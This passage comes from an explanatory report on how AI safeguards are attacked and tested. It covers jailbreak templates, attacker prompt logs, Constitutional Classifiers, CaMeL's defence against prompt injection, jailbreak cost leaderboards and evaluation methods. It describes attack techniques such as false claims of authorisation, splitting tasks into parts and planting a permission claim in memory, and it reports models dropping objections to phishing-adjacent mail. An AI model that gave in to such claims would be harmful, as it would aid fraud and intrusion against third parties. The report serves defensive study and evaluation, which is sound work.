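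Most of these jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for games and stories, because both ask the model to play a character. Shen and colleagues expected this to make them hard to detect by meaning, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a two-dimensional map that leaves out most of the information in the text. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on examples, and it at first missed only 0.2% of such jailbreaks. Popular templates are therefore crude attacks against a detector that has learned them, even though they contain no gibberish.

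People also disguise harmful requests as innocent without copying a template. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a jailbreak contest with nine tasks. The most common technique used alone was to present the request as part of something innocent, which 36 participants tried. It was also the only technique that appeared in at least one successful attack on every task, although two others had more total successes when used alone.

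### What criminals type

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' computers. The attackers had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini to steal passwords, run scams and build software for flooding websites with traffic. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the prompts. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

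Many attackers claimed to own the target, or said they were in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Others split a job into parts that looked harmless. One saved a claim of permission in the model's long-term memory so it would apply to every later session.

In one case, an operator was sending bulk mail to addresses from several sources. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection after the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own website, even though the operator had elsewhere described the lists as third-party audiences.

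The models did ask some attackers for written authorisation and refuse others outright, and at least one attacker then switched to a model without safeguards. Talos doesn't report how often any of this happened, so its analysis shows which methods worked but not their success rates. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a separate set of captured logs in which an attacker repeatedly presented an intrusion as an authorised security test.

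Talos also found one set of instructions, apparently from a legitimate bug hunter, that listed the systems the model was allowed to test. A filter that looks for strange text would flag neither the bug hunter's instructions nor the criminals'. A test full of gibberish therefore misrepresents unskilled attackers as well as experts.

The objection may still be right that developers don't need to test against experts, but they do need to test with what ordinary attackers actually send. This average-case testing still takes fairly little effort, because such natural-looking attacks are easy to write.

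### Attackers who leave no trace

Careful attackers are less likely to appear in records of attacks. Talos has its logs because, in its words, "actors make mistakes", and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had exposed them online by accident. Even so, Talos found some very capable attackers, and Google reports that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China use AI at every stage of their operations. Nobody can tell from the logs how large this skilled minority is.

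The phishing studies have a similar gap. Draganovic and colleagues explain that the company's detector blocked pages with high scores and treated pages with low scores as legitimate. Analysts saw only the pages with scores in between, so they may never have seen the most successful disguises.

Suppose a detector receives 900 badly made phishing pages and 100 well-disguised ones, with these invented results:

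| | Blocked | Sent to analysts | Treated as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly made | 585 | 270 | 45 |
| Well disguised | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Only 10 of the 280 pages that the analysts see (about 4%) are well disguised, compared with 80 of the 125 (64%) that get through unnoticed. An analyst could honestly report that nearly all evasive pages were badly made and be wrong about most of the ones that got through. Apruzzese and colleagues recognised that they couldn't rule out hidden gradient attacks. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

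Logs also show only what attackers did against the defences of the time. As long as a false claim of permission works, attackers have no reason to try anything harder. If developers block it, some attackers will give up and others will change their methods, as spammers did when filters began to catch the words they used.

Jailbreak prompts shared on forums in 2023 may have grown longer in response to better safeguards. Their average length peaked in June, September and November, the months in which OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with better safeguards, though three peaks are too few to prove a connection. When Shen and colleagues tested the November version, about 71% of the prompts now worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. An amateur could make changes on that scale, so the drop in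 success may have overstated the protection.

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a detector goes out of date when attackers aren't targeting it. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023, choosing reusable jailbreaks written by people because they thought these were the most common. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

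That is a good result for average-case testing with regular updates. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so their experiment measures ordinary drift. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts could also go wrong if attackers found a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as harmless and then be trained on those labels. Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate check that tries a suspected jailbreak on several known harmful questions.

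### When one expert's method reaches everyone

Unskilled attackers can copy skilled ones. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks they collected into 131 families of similar prompts. On average, each of the 11 largest families spread to seven sources through 24 accounts over 208 days. Jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to get from Reddit or Discord to websites that collect prompts. Some people on those websites offered jailbreaks packaged with a model as a ready-made service. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

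Most methods spread much less widely. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted 42 days on average. Some people on Discord asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection, and one family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Secrecy slows copying, but it also keeps effective attacks out of the public collections that developers use for testing.

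Copied jailbreaks also stop working as models improve. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time on models of that year, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. These rates are low for a single attempt but matter more when a large community keeps trying. AI systems that automatically search for attacks further reduce the skill needed.

The share of attackers who are experts is therefore a poor guide to the share of attacks that use methods devised by experts. A developer also needs to know how quickly these methods spread and how much damage they can do before the defence is updated.

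### The same filter in two services

The expected loss from attacks depends on how many there are, how often they succeed and how much each success costs:

expected loss = n₁r₁c₁ + n₂r₂c₂ + …

Here nᵢ is the number of attacks of type i, rᵢ is their success rate, and cᵢ is the average loss per success. The weighted average from a test leaves out cᵢ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mail service and a language model use the same filter. Each receives a million attacks a year, all but 10 of them from unskilled attackers. The filter lets through 1% of the unskilled attacks and 60% of the skilled ones, and every attack that gets through succeeds. Each successful attack costs the mail service $1. A successful unskilled attack also costs the model's developer $1, but a successful skilled attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster, for an average cost of $10 million.

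| Per year | Mail service | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from unskilled attacks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from skilled attacks | $6 | $60 million |
| Saved by halving unskilled successes | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Saved by halving skilled successes | $3 | $30 million |

A test with only typical attacks predicts a loss of $10,000 for both services. For the mail service, this is correct to within 0.1%, and spending money to stop experts would be a waste. This fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that a defence can be valuable even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge. For the language model, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 6,000. The filter is still worth having because it prevents about $990,000 in losses from unskilled attacks, but the test gives almost no information about the main risk.

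A more representative sample would not solve this. If testers drew 1,000 attacks at random from the model's real traffic, they would have about a 1% chance of including even one skilled attack. The developer wouldn't learn much from experience either. With six successful skilled attacks a year, the chance of a disaster in any year is only about 0.6%, so the developer could go decades without one and conclude that the filter was good enough.

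The two services also differ in whether they can recover from a mistake. If an expert's method spreads until a tenth of all attacks on the mail service use it, the expected loss rises from about $27 a day to $189. If the service notices and retrains its filter within a week, the extra loss comes to about $1,100. The mail service can therefore wait until a new attack succeeds before fixing its filter, but the model's developer can't do the same if the first serious success may be the disaster.

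Average-case testing is enough when losses are small, similar in size and quick to repair, and when the test attacks resemble real ones. The type of product doesn't determine whether these conditions hold. In the example, skilled attacks cause half of the total loss once each success costs about $1,700. A company that could lose $50,000 to a single well-aimed phishing message is far above that figure, even though the product is only a mail filter.

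Nobody knows precisely how many skilled attackers there are, but in the two original cases that hardly matters. If the mail service faced 100 times as many as assumed, they would add only $600 to its expected loss. If the model faced a hundredth as many as assumed, the expected loss from them would still be $600,000, or 60 times the loss the test predicted.

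## Which defences have held up under hard testing, and within what limits?

A few defences have kept much of their measured strength under serious attack by skilled people. Each protects only against certain attacks, and most make the system noticeably less accurate, less useful or more expensive to run.

### Adversarial training

Both of the defences that held up in *Obfuscated Gradients* used adversarial training, which shows the classifier attacked images with the correct labels. The developer looks for the parameters θ that give

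minimum over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ maximum, over allowed x′, of L(f_θ(x′), y) ] }

The part in braces is the average worst-case error that Carlini and colleagues use to measure robustness. An attack makes that error as large as possible, and training then adjusts θ to make it smaller.

The worst input x′ depends on the classifier's parameters θ, so attacks go out of date as the classifier learns. Suppose the score for the correct label is a + b, and the attacker can change a and b by up to 0.5 each. The worst attack lowers both and reduces the score by 1. Training on that attack might change the score to a − b. The old attack then has no effect, because lowering a subtracts 0.5 and lowering b adds it back. But a new attack that lowers a and raises b reduces the score by 1 again.

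The training program therefore has to attack the current version of the classifier at every update. Three common methods compared in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) use ten-step attacks, so each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of standard attacks that produces new images for each classifier. The usual setting is CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. They reported about 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, compared with about 50% for adversarial training in 2018. They predicted that larger models and more training would raise this to about 90% at most. The classifier in fifth place scores 70.7%, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

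Many image defences survived AutoAttack but fell to a custom attack. This is less likely with adversarially trained classifiers, because adversarial training doesn't hide the gradients that an attacker needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a differently designed attack on the leading classifiers gave almost the same results as AutoAttack.

The protection makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 82% to 94% of them correctly, while an ordinary classifier labelled 99.4% correctly.

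It can also leave a classifier open to other kinds of change. Consider two invented classifiers for images with 1,000 pixels. In both, the correct label leads by 0.2, and the table shows how far an attacker can reduce that lead:

| Classifier | Every pixel changed by 0.03 | One pixel changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.01 on every pixel | 0.3 (label flips) | 0.005 (label holds) |
| Weight of 1 on one pixel, 0 on the rest | 0.03 (label holds) | 0.5 (label flips) |

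Training against small changes to every pixel favours the second classifier, which can be fooled by changing a single pixel. Real networks are more complicated, but *Auto-ART* also found that testing with several kinds of change exposes failures that testing with only one kind misses.

### Certificates and their radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable kind, because it works with almost any classifier:

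1. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins.
3. From the votes, it calculates a lower limit p₀ for the winner's true share and an upper limit p₁ for the runner-up's.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified radius as

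r = (σ ÷ 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁) ]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p₀ is 90% and p₁ is 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof works because altering the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new copies largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. At worst, a move of length d reduces the winner's share to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). In that worst case, the share is 75% after a move of 0.3 and 50% after 0.64, when the winner loses its majority.

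This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far outside the radius. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to every number.

A larger radius requires either more noise, which makes the image harder to classify, or a more one-sided vote. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, by the rule of three other labels could still have a share of up to 0.3%, which limits the radius to about 1.37. The classifier also has to run 1,000 times to label one image.

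Cullen and colleagues accept the proofs but argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for nearby pictures, not that it is right. If an attacker has already pushed a picture of a truck well into the region for "ship", it can be certified as a ship. They give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every picture the same label with a share of 75%. With σ at 0.5, it would certify every picture to a radius of 0.34, however often the label was wrong.

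Researchers avoid this problem by counting a certificate only when the label is correct, which they can check on their test images. The operator of a deployed system doesn't know the correct labels. The operator can still use a certificate to rule out that small changes to a genuine picture would change its label, but not to tell whether someone has already tampered with a picture.

Attackers can also make changes that the proof doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture. The guarantees for SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check have a similar limit, since fluent jailbreaks don't meet their conditions. Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and therefore recommend restricting access to it. But an attacker who has the model can calculate the certificate anyway.

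Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. That is a plausible worry about how people use certificates, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

For language models, the most heavily tested defence is a pair of guards that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many examples of both kinds. The researchers translated and paraphrased them, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. The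 output guard scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

They then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One seemed to at first, but only because a software error kept sending text to the user after the guard had flagged it.

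However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a version that refused less and needed less computing. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the participants had not attacked this version. Sharma and colleagues also used their collection of jailbreak attempts to choose its thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better.

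A public contest in February 2025 produced the first universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker couldn't do. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

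Anthropic's testers later found that attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in coded language. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. To save computation, they then added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal state. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed that state to write its answer.

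A serious break in these tests means an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Version | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
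| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports 87% fewer refusals than the 2025 version, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the retuned older guards in the table.

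The claim that the final version is harder to break rests on weaker evidence, about 1,736 hours of attack that produced a single break. If the final version were no better than the oldest one in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The number of attempts is also only a rough measure of effort, because a skilled attacker may need far fewer.

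How well the two-stage version held up depended heavily on who attacked it. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

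These guards also cover only the subjects in their constitution. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological weapons, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Guards that run on a company's servers can't protect a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the user can run the model without the guards.

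### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on a model to recognise or resist an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which instead limits what an AI agent can do after reading a malicious instruction.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the minutes of Monday's meeting to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work:

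1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the minutes, look up the colleague's address, send the email.
2. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts information from them, but it can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program, not a language model, carries out the steps. It records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed security rules.

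An instruction hidden in the minutes can't add a step such as forwarding the user's passwords, because the model that wrote the program never received it. An attacker could still corrupt the data, for example by changing the colleague's address if it comes from the minutes. The rules can then block the email or require the user's confirmation, because the recipient came from an untrusted source.

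CaMeL's protection is unaffected by how natural the injected text looks, but it depends on the security rules and on users reading each confirmation request before they approve it. It also doesn't stop an injection that only makes a summary false, since a false summary requires no forbidden action.

On AgentDojo, the test with office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks are hard to fit into this design. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, nobody can write the program before reading the email.

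### What it costs to break a model

Tests by different companies are hard to compare because the attackers, questions and rewards all differ. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a leaderboard comparing four leading models under the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

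| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one would pay:

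cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

They then adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to come across than ten different tricks.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and gives the most promising tenth another 95 attempts. That averages 17.5 attempts, or about $0.88, per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is universal, finding it costs about $88. Giving every candidate all 103 attempts would cost about $515.

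When no candidate works, the calculation gives only a lower limit on the attacker's cost. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3 in 1,000, so the attacker should expect to try at least 333 candidates. After 2,000 failures, that number would be 667, and the lower limit would double even if the defence stayed the same. It would also double if the developer doubled its prices. The $14,000 figure therefore partly reflects the size of the test, and the true cost could be far higher.

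That limit also applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they were too expensive at this scale, so Claude and GPT withstood only a static set of attacks. In the earlier study of Claude models, an adaptive search succeeded on 5% of harmful requests to Fable 5, although those requests covered other subjects too.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because the ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their formula. Their automated judge missed about 24% of real successes, so it could have scored a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests at about 73%, just below the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too low. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, since human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from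 earlier versions of these models.

Neither the new Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology, where the previous Grok had ten. In the other four fields, the new Grok did no better than the previous one. A single price for a whole model hides such differences between fields.

Newer models have since replaced some of these. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for the earlier GPT model.

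### Strength, or only the effort so far?

None of these defences depends mainly on a surface feature of known attacks. Adversarial training generates new attacks as the classifier changes, while smoothing and CaMeL don't need to recognise an attack. Constitutional Classifiers do, but they also check the model's answer, which must contain the forbidden information for the attack to be useful.

Attackers can disguise the answer, but this can reduce its quality. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two such disguises, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Developers can't count on this drop, however. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappeared as models became more capable.

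The main evidence for smoothing is a proof, and for CaMeL it is the design, so more effort by attackers doesn't weaken either guarantee as long as its conditions hold. Attackers will look for a way around the conditions or a mistake in the software. The evidence for adversarial training and Constitutional Classifiers is that people tried to break them and mostly failed, so its strength depends on how good those attempts were.

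Some defences still prove stronger than others when tested with equal effort. The same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the others. Davies's team broke one model in ten minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The extra time shows that the newer safeguards were stronger, but it doesn't show that they were secure, since AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

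Davies attributes most of the gain to developers' targeted work on safeguards and only a little to models becoming more capable. Timm and colleagues similarly credit the results of the leaderboard's two strongest models to more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, had doubted until recently that effective defences against misuse were possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Davies is more cautious because his team has found a more sophisticated attack each time the defenders improved.

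## How should a defence be tested so that a good result means something?

A company might sell a guard for an email assistant, an AI agent that reads a user's mail and can send messages. Suppose its testers send the guarded assistant 1,000 prompt injections, each designed to make it forward a planted document to a stranger. If ten succeed, the company can report "99% of attacks blocked". The testers need to take several more steps to find out how far to trust that figure, and each step guards against a particular mistake.

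### Decide in advance what would count as failure

The first step is to state the threat model. Without one, the developer can dismiss any successful attack by saying the defence was never meant to stop it. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) advises developers to turn each rule for users into a requirement for the defence. For example, a rule against using the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the defence prevent this. The developer should also state its assumptions and the kinds of attacker it has in mind.

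Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has little practical use, but doesn't refute the developers' claims. For the email guard, a reasonable threat model would be an attacker who knows how the guard works, can send the user any email, and has up to 100 tries per document.

The testers should then write down which property of attacks the guard relies on, and include attacks that lack it. Otherwise they may test the guard only on what it was built to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their case studies by reading the defence's description for reasons it might still fail, and recorded these initial hypotheses and the experiments that followed. Pratap and colleagues also fixed their predictions in advance. The company trained its guard on published injections, so the guard probably relies on their wording. The test therefore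 needs injections that read like ordinary office messages.

Testing a defence against more attacks of the same kind achieves little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of two popular image attacks whose main difference is that one starts from a random point.

### Switch the defence off

Next, the testers run the same 1,000 attacks on the assistant without the guard. Suppose 37 succeed. The assistant resists 96.3% of the attacks by itself, and the guard reduces successes from 37 to 10. That is a real benefit, but the company had credited the guard with making 990 attacks fail, when it accounted for only about 27 of those failures.

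Running the attack without the defence exposes faulty attacks. If an attack fails even then, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the protective parts of a system and keeping any other changes the developers made, because one of those changes may be stopping the attack. If the defence has an adjustable setting, weakening the defence should make the attack succeed more often. The testers could raise the guard's threshold until it blocks nothing, and check that the success rate rises to the undefended level.

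Shi and colleagues attacked an undefended Gemini 2.0 before they tested any defences. In every setting, at least one of their three automated attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the test conversations, so they knew the attacks worked. They also warn that a model can seem secure only because it is bad at following instructions, including an attacker's. A more capable successor may be easier to attack.

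### Keep the attack types apart

Of the company's 1,000 attacks, 600 contained gibberish, and none of these succeeded. Another 380 came from public templates, and 2 succeeded. Only 20 looked like office messages, and 8 of those succeeded. The 99% score mostly reflects how few natural-looking attacks the testers included. These attacks succeeded 40% of the time, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%, so the testers need to run more of them.

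Separating results by what the attacker achieves also helps. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, guidance from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests on an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely by task. The average gave sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as downloading and running a malicious program, which had a high success rate.

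An attacker can choose whichever method works best on each target, so testers also need a success rate for all the attacks combined. Suppose one attack obtains 30 of 100 documents and another obtains a different 30. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who uses both gets 60 documents. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend recording, for each target, whether any attack succeeded.

### Count the honest messages it blocks

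The company's report doesn't say how much legitimate mail the guard blocks. The testers should choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate and keep it for every attack. For any defence that can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting an ROC curve, which shows the trade-off across all thresholds.

To set this rate, the testers need a sample of everyday mail and a separate set of harmless messages that resemble attacks, for example because they contain words such as "ignore" or "password". A guard trained on injections may learn to react to these words wherever they appear, and would then block a colleague's message that says, "Please ignore my last email, the meeting is on Tuesday." The testers could use a public test of excessive refusal, such as OR-Bench, but harmless messages from the company's own customers would be more realistic.

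Suppose the guard wrongly blocks 1% of everyday messages and 25% of the harmless lookalikes. If lookalikes make up 2% of a customer's legitimate mail, 10,000 legitimate messages will include 200 of them. The guard will block 50 of those and 98 of the other 9,800. The overall false-positive rate is about 1.5%, but a third of the false alarms fall on the lookalikes, which are only 2% of the mail. Even 1% may be too much in practice, since Shi and colleagues call it a high rate.

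### Hold back whole families of attack

A defence can do well on attacks it has learned, so testers should keep some families of attack out of both training and calibration. Splitting one collection at random doesn't achieve this. If 50 attacks are variations on the same template, some will end up in the training half and some in the test half, and the defence will only have to recognise attacks very similar to those it was trained on.

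Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They trained classifiers on small changes to every pixel, then tested them on six other kinds of attack, including warping and artificial fog and snow that a program had arranged to do the most damage. They scored each classifier like this:

score = 100 × (its accuracy under an attack) ÷ (the best accuracy from training on that same attack)

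where both accuracies are totals over six attack strengths. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as one trained for that attack.

| Size of pixel change in training | Score on the familiar attack | Average score on six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 72 | 42 |
| 8 | 83 | 42 |
| 16 | 89 | 38 |
| 32 | 88 | 32 |

Increasing the size from 4 to 16 raised the score on the familiar attack by 17 points but lowered the score on the unfamiliar one by about 5. A developer who tested only with the familiar attack would have taken the gain for steady progress.

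Google found a more uneven pattern when it trained Gemini 2.5, a model it has since replaced, to resist prompt injections. The training material contained attacks that misused the email function but none that misused the calendar. Shi and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks on both functions, with these success rates on the old and new models:

| Attack | Email (in training) | Calendar (held back) |
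|---|---|---|
| TAP, natural language | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, natural language | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Resistance to Beam Search, which uses random tokens, carried over fully to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly did. If Google had tested the calendar only with Beam Search, the defence would have looked completely successful.

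Held-back attacks lose their value once developers have used the results to improve the defence. They then need new ones for the next test.

### Show how success grows with effort

The company allowed one try per attack, but a real attacker can send another email. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Testers should therefore plot the success rate against the number of tries and report how many tries they made before stopping. They can also plot it against money spent, as FAR.AI did when estimating the cost of breaking a model.

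Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps in an attack. If the success rate goes up, the testers had stopped too early. Testers can also find mistakes in an attack by plotting its success rate against the size of the change it may make to an image. The curve should never fall as larger changes are allowed, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. If the curve levels off below 100%, something is wrong with the attack.

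### Let people who know the design attack it

CAISI and AISI developed new attacks specifically for the Claude model in CAISI's tests. They used some of the agent's tasks to develop the attacks and others to test them, so that the result wouldn't depend on tricks that fitted only one task. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

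Developers know their own design best, but they also want the attacks to fail. Carlini and colleagues tell developers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break what they have built. AISI recommends bringing in third parties to run the tests or to assess the developers' evidence.

Testers should also keep the older attacks in the test. Shi and colleagues tried three automated attacks on eight defences, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, the version aimed at the defence did worse than the version developed without it. They suspect that the defence sometimes gave the attack's search misleading feedback without removing the weakness. The fairest measure of a defence is the result of whichever version did better against it.

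With enough people attacking, every current model may fail. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and broke each of them at least once. The failure rates were more informative. They differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

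### Check the judge by hand

In the email test, a program can check whether the document left the mailbox, but jailbreak tests usually depend on an error-prone automated judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

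They then compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, obtained from models of the time using 17 jailbreak methods. A judge that counted anything except an explicit refusal as a success rated the answers 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks above the more useful ones. One reason is that many jailbreaks made the models less capable, so the models gave poor answers even when they stopped refusing.

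Their own judge, StrongREJECT, takes quality into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer that rates 0.25 on both therefore scores 0.25 instead of counting as a full success. These scores averaged only 0.01 higher than the human ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that used the same underlying model. StrongREJECT did consistently well on two collections of answers, while methods that asked for a single overall verdict did worse.

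People still need to check a sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a version of StrongREJECT to select successful attacks, but its human reviewers rejected many of them. It also found harmful requests on which several automated judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding more judges doesn't replace human reviewers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of successes that people confirm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. If a judge marks 30% of attacks as successful and people confirm 60% of the successes they check, the corrected rate is 18%. This removes false successes but doesn't account for missed ones, so testers should also check some reported failures. If 5% of those turn out to be successes, they add 0.05 × 70%, or 3.5 percentage points, for a total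 of 21.5%.

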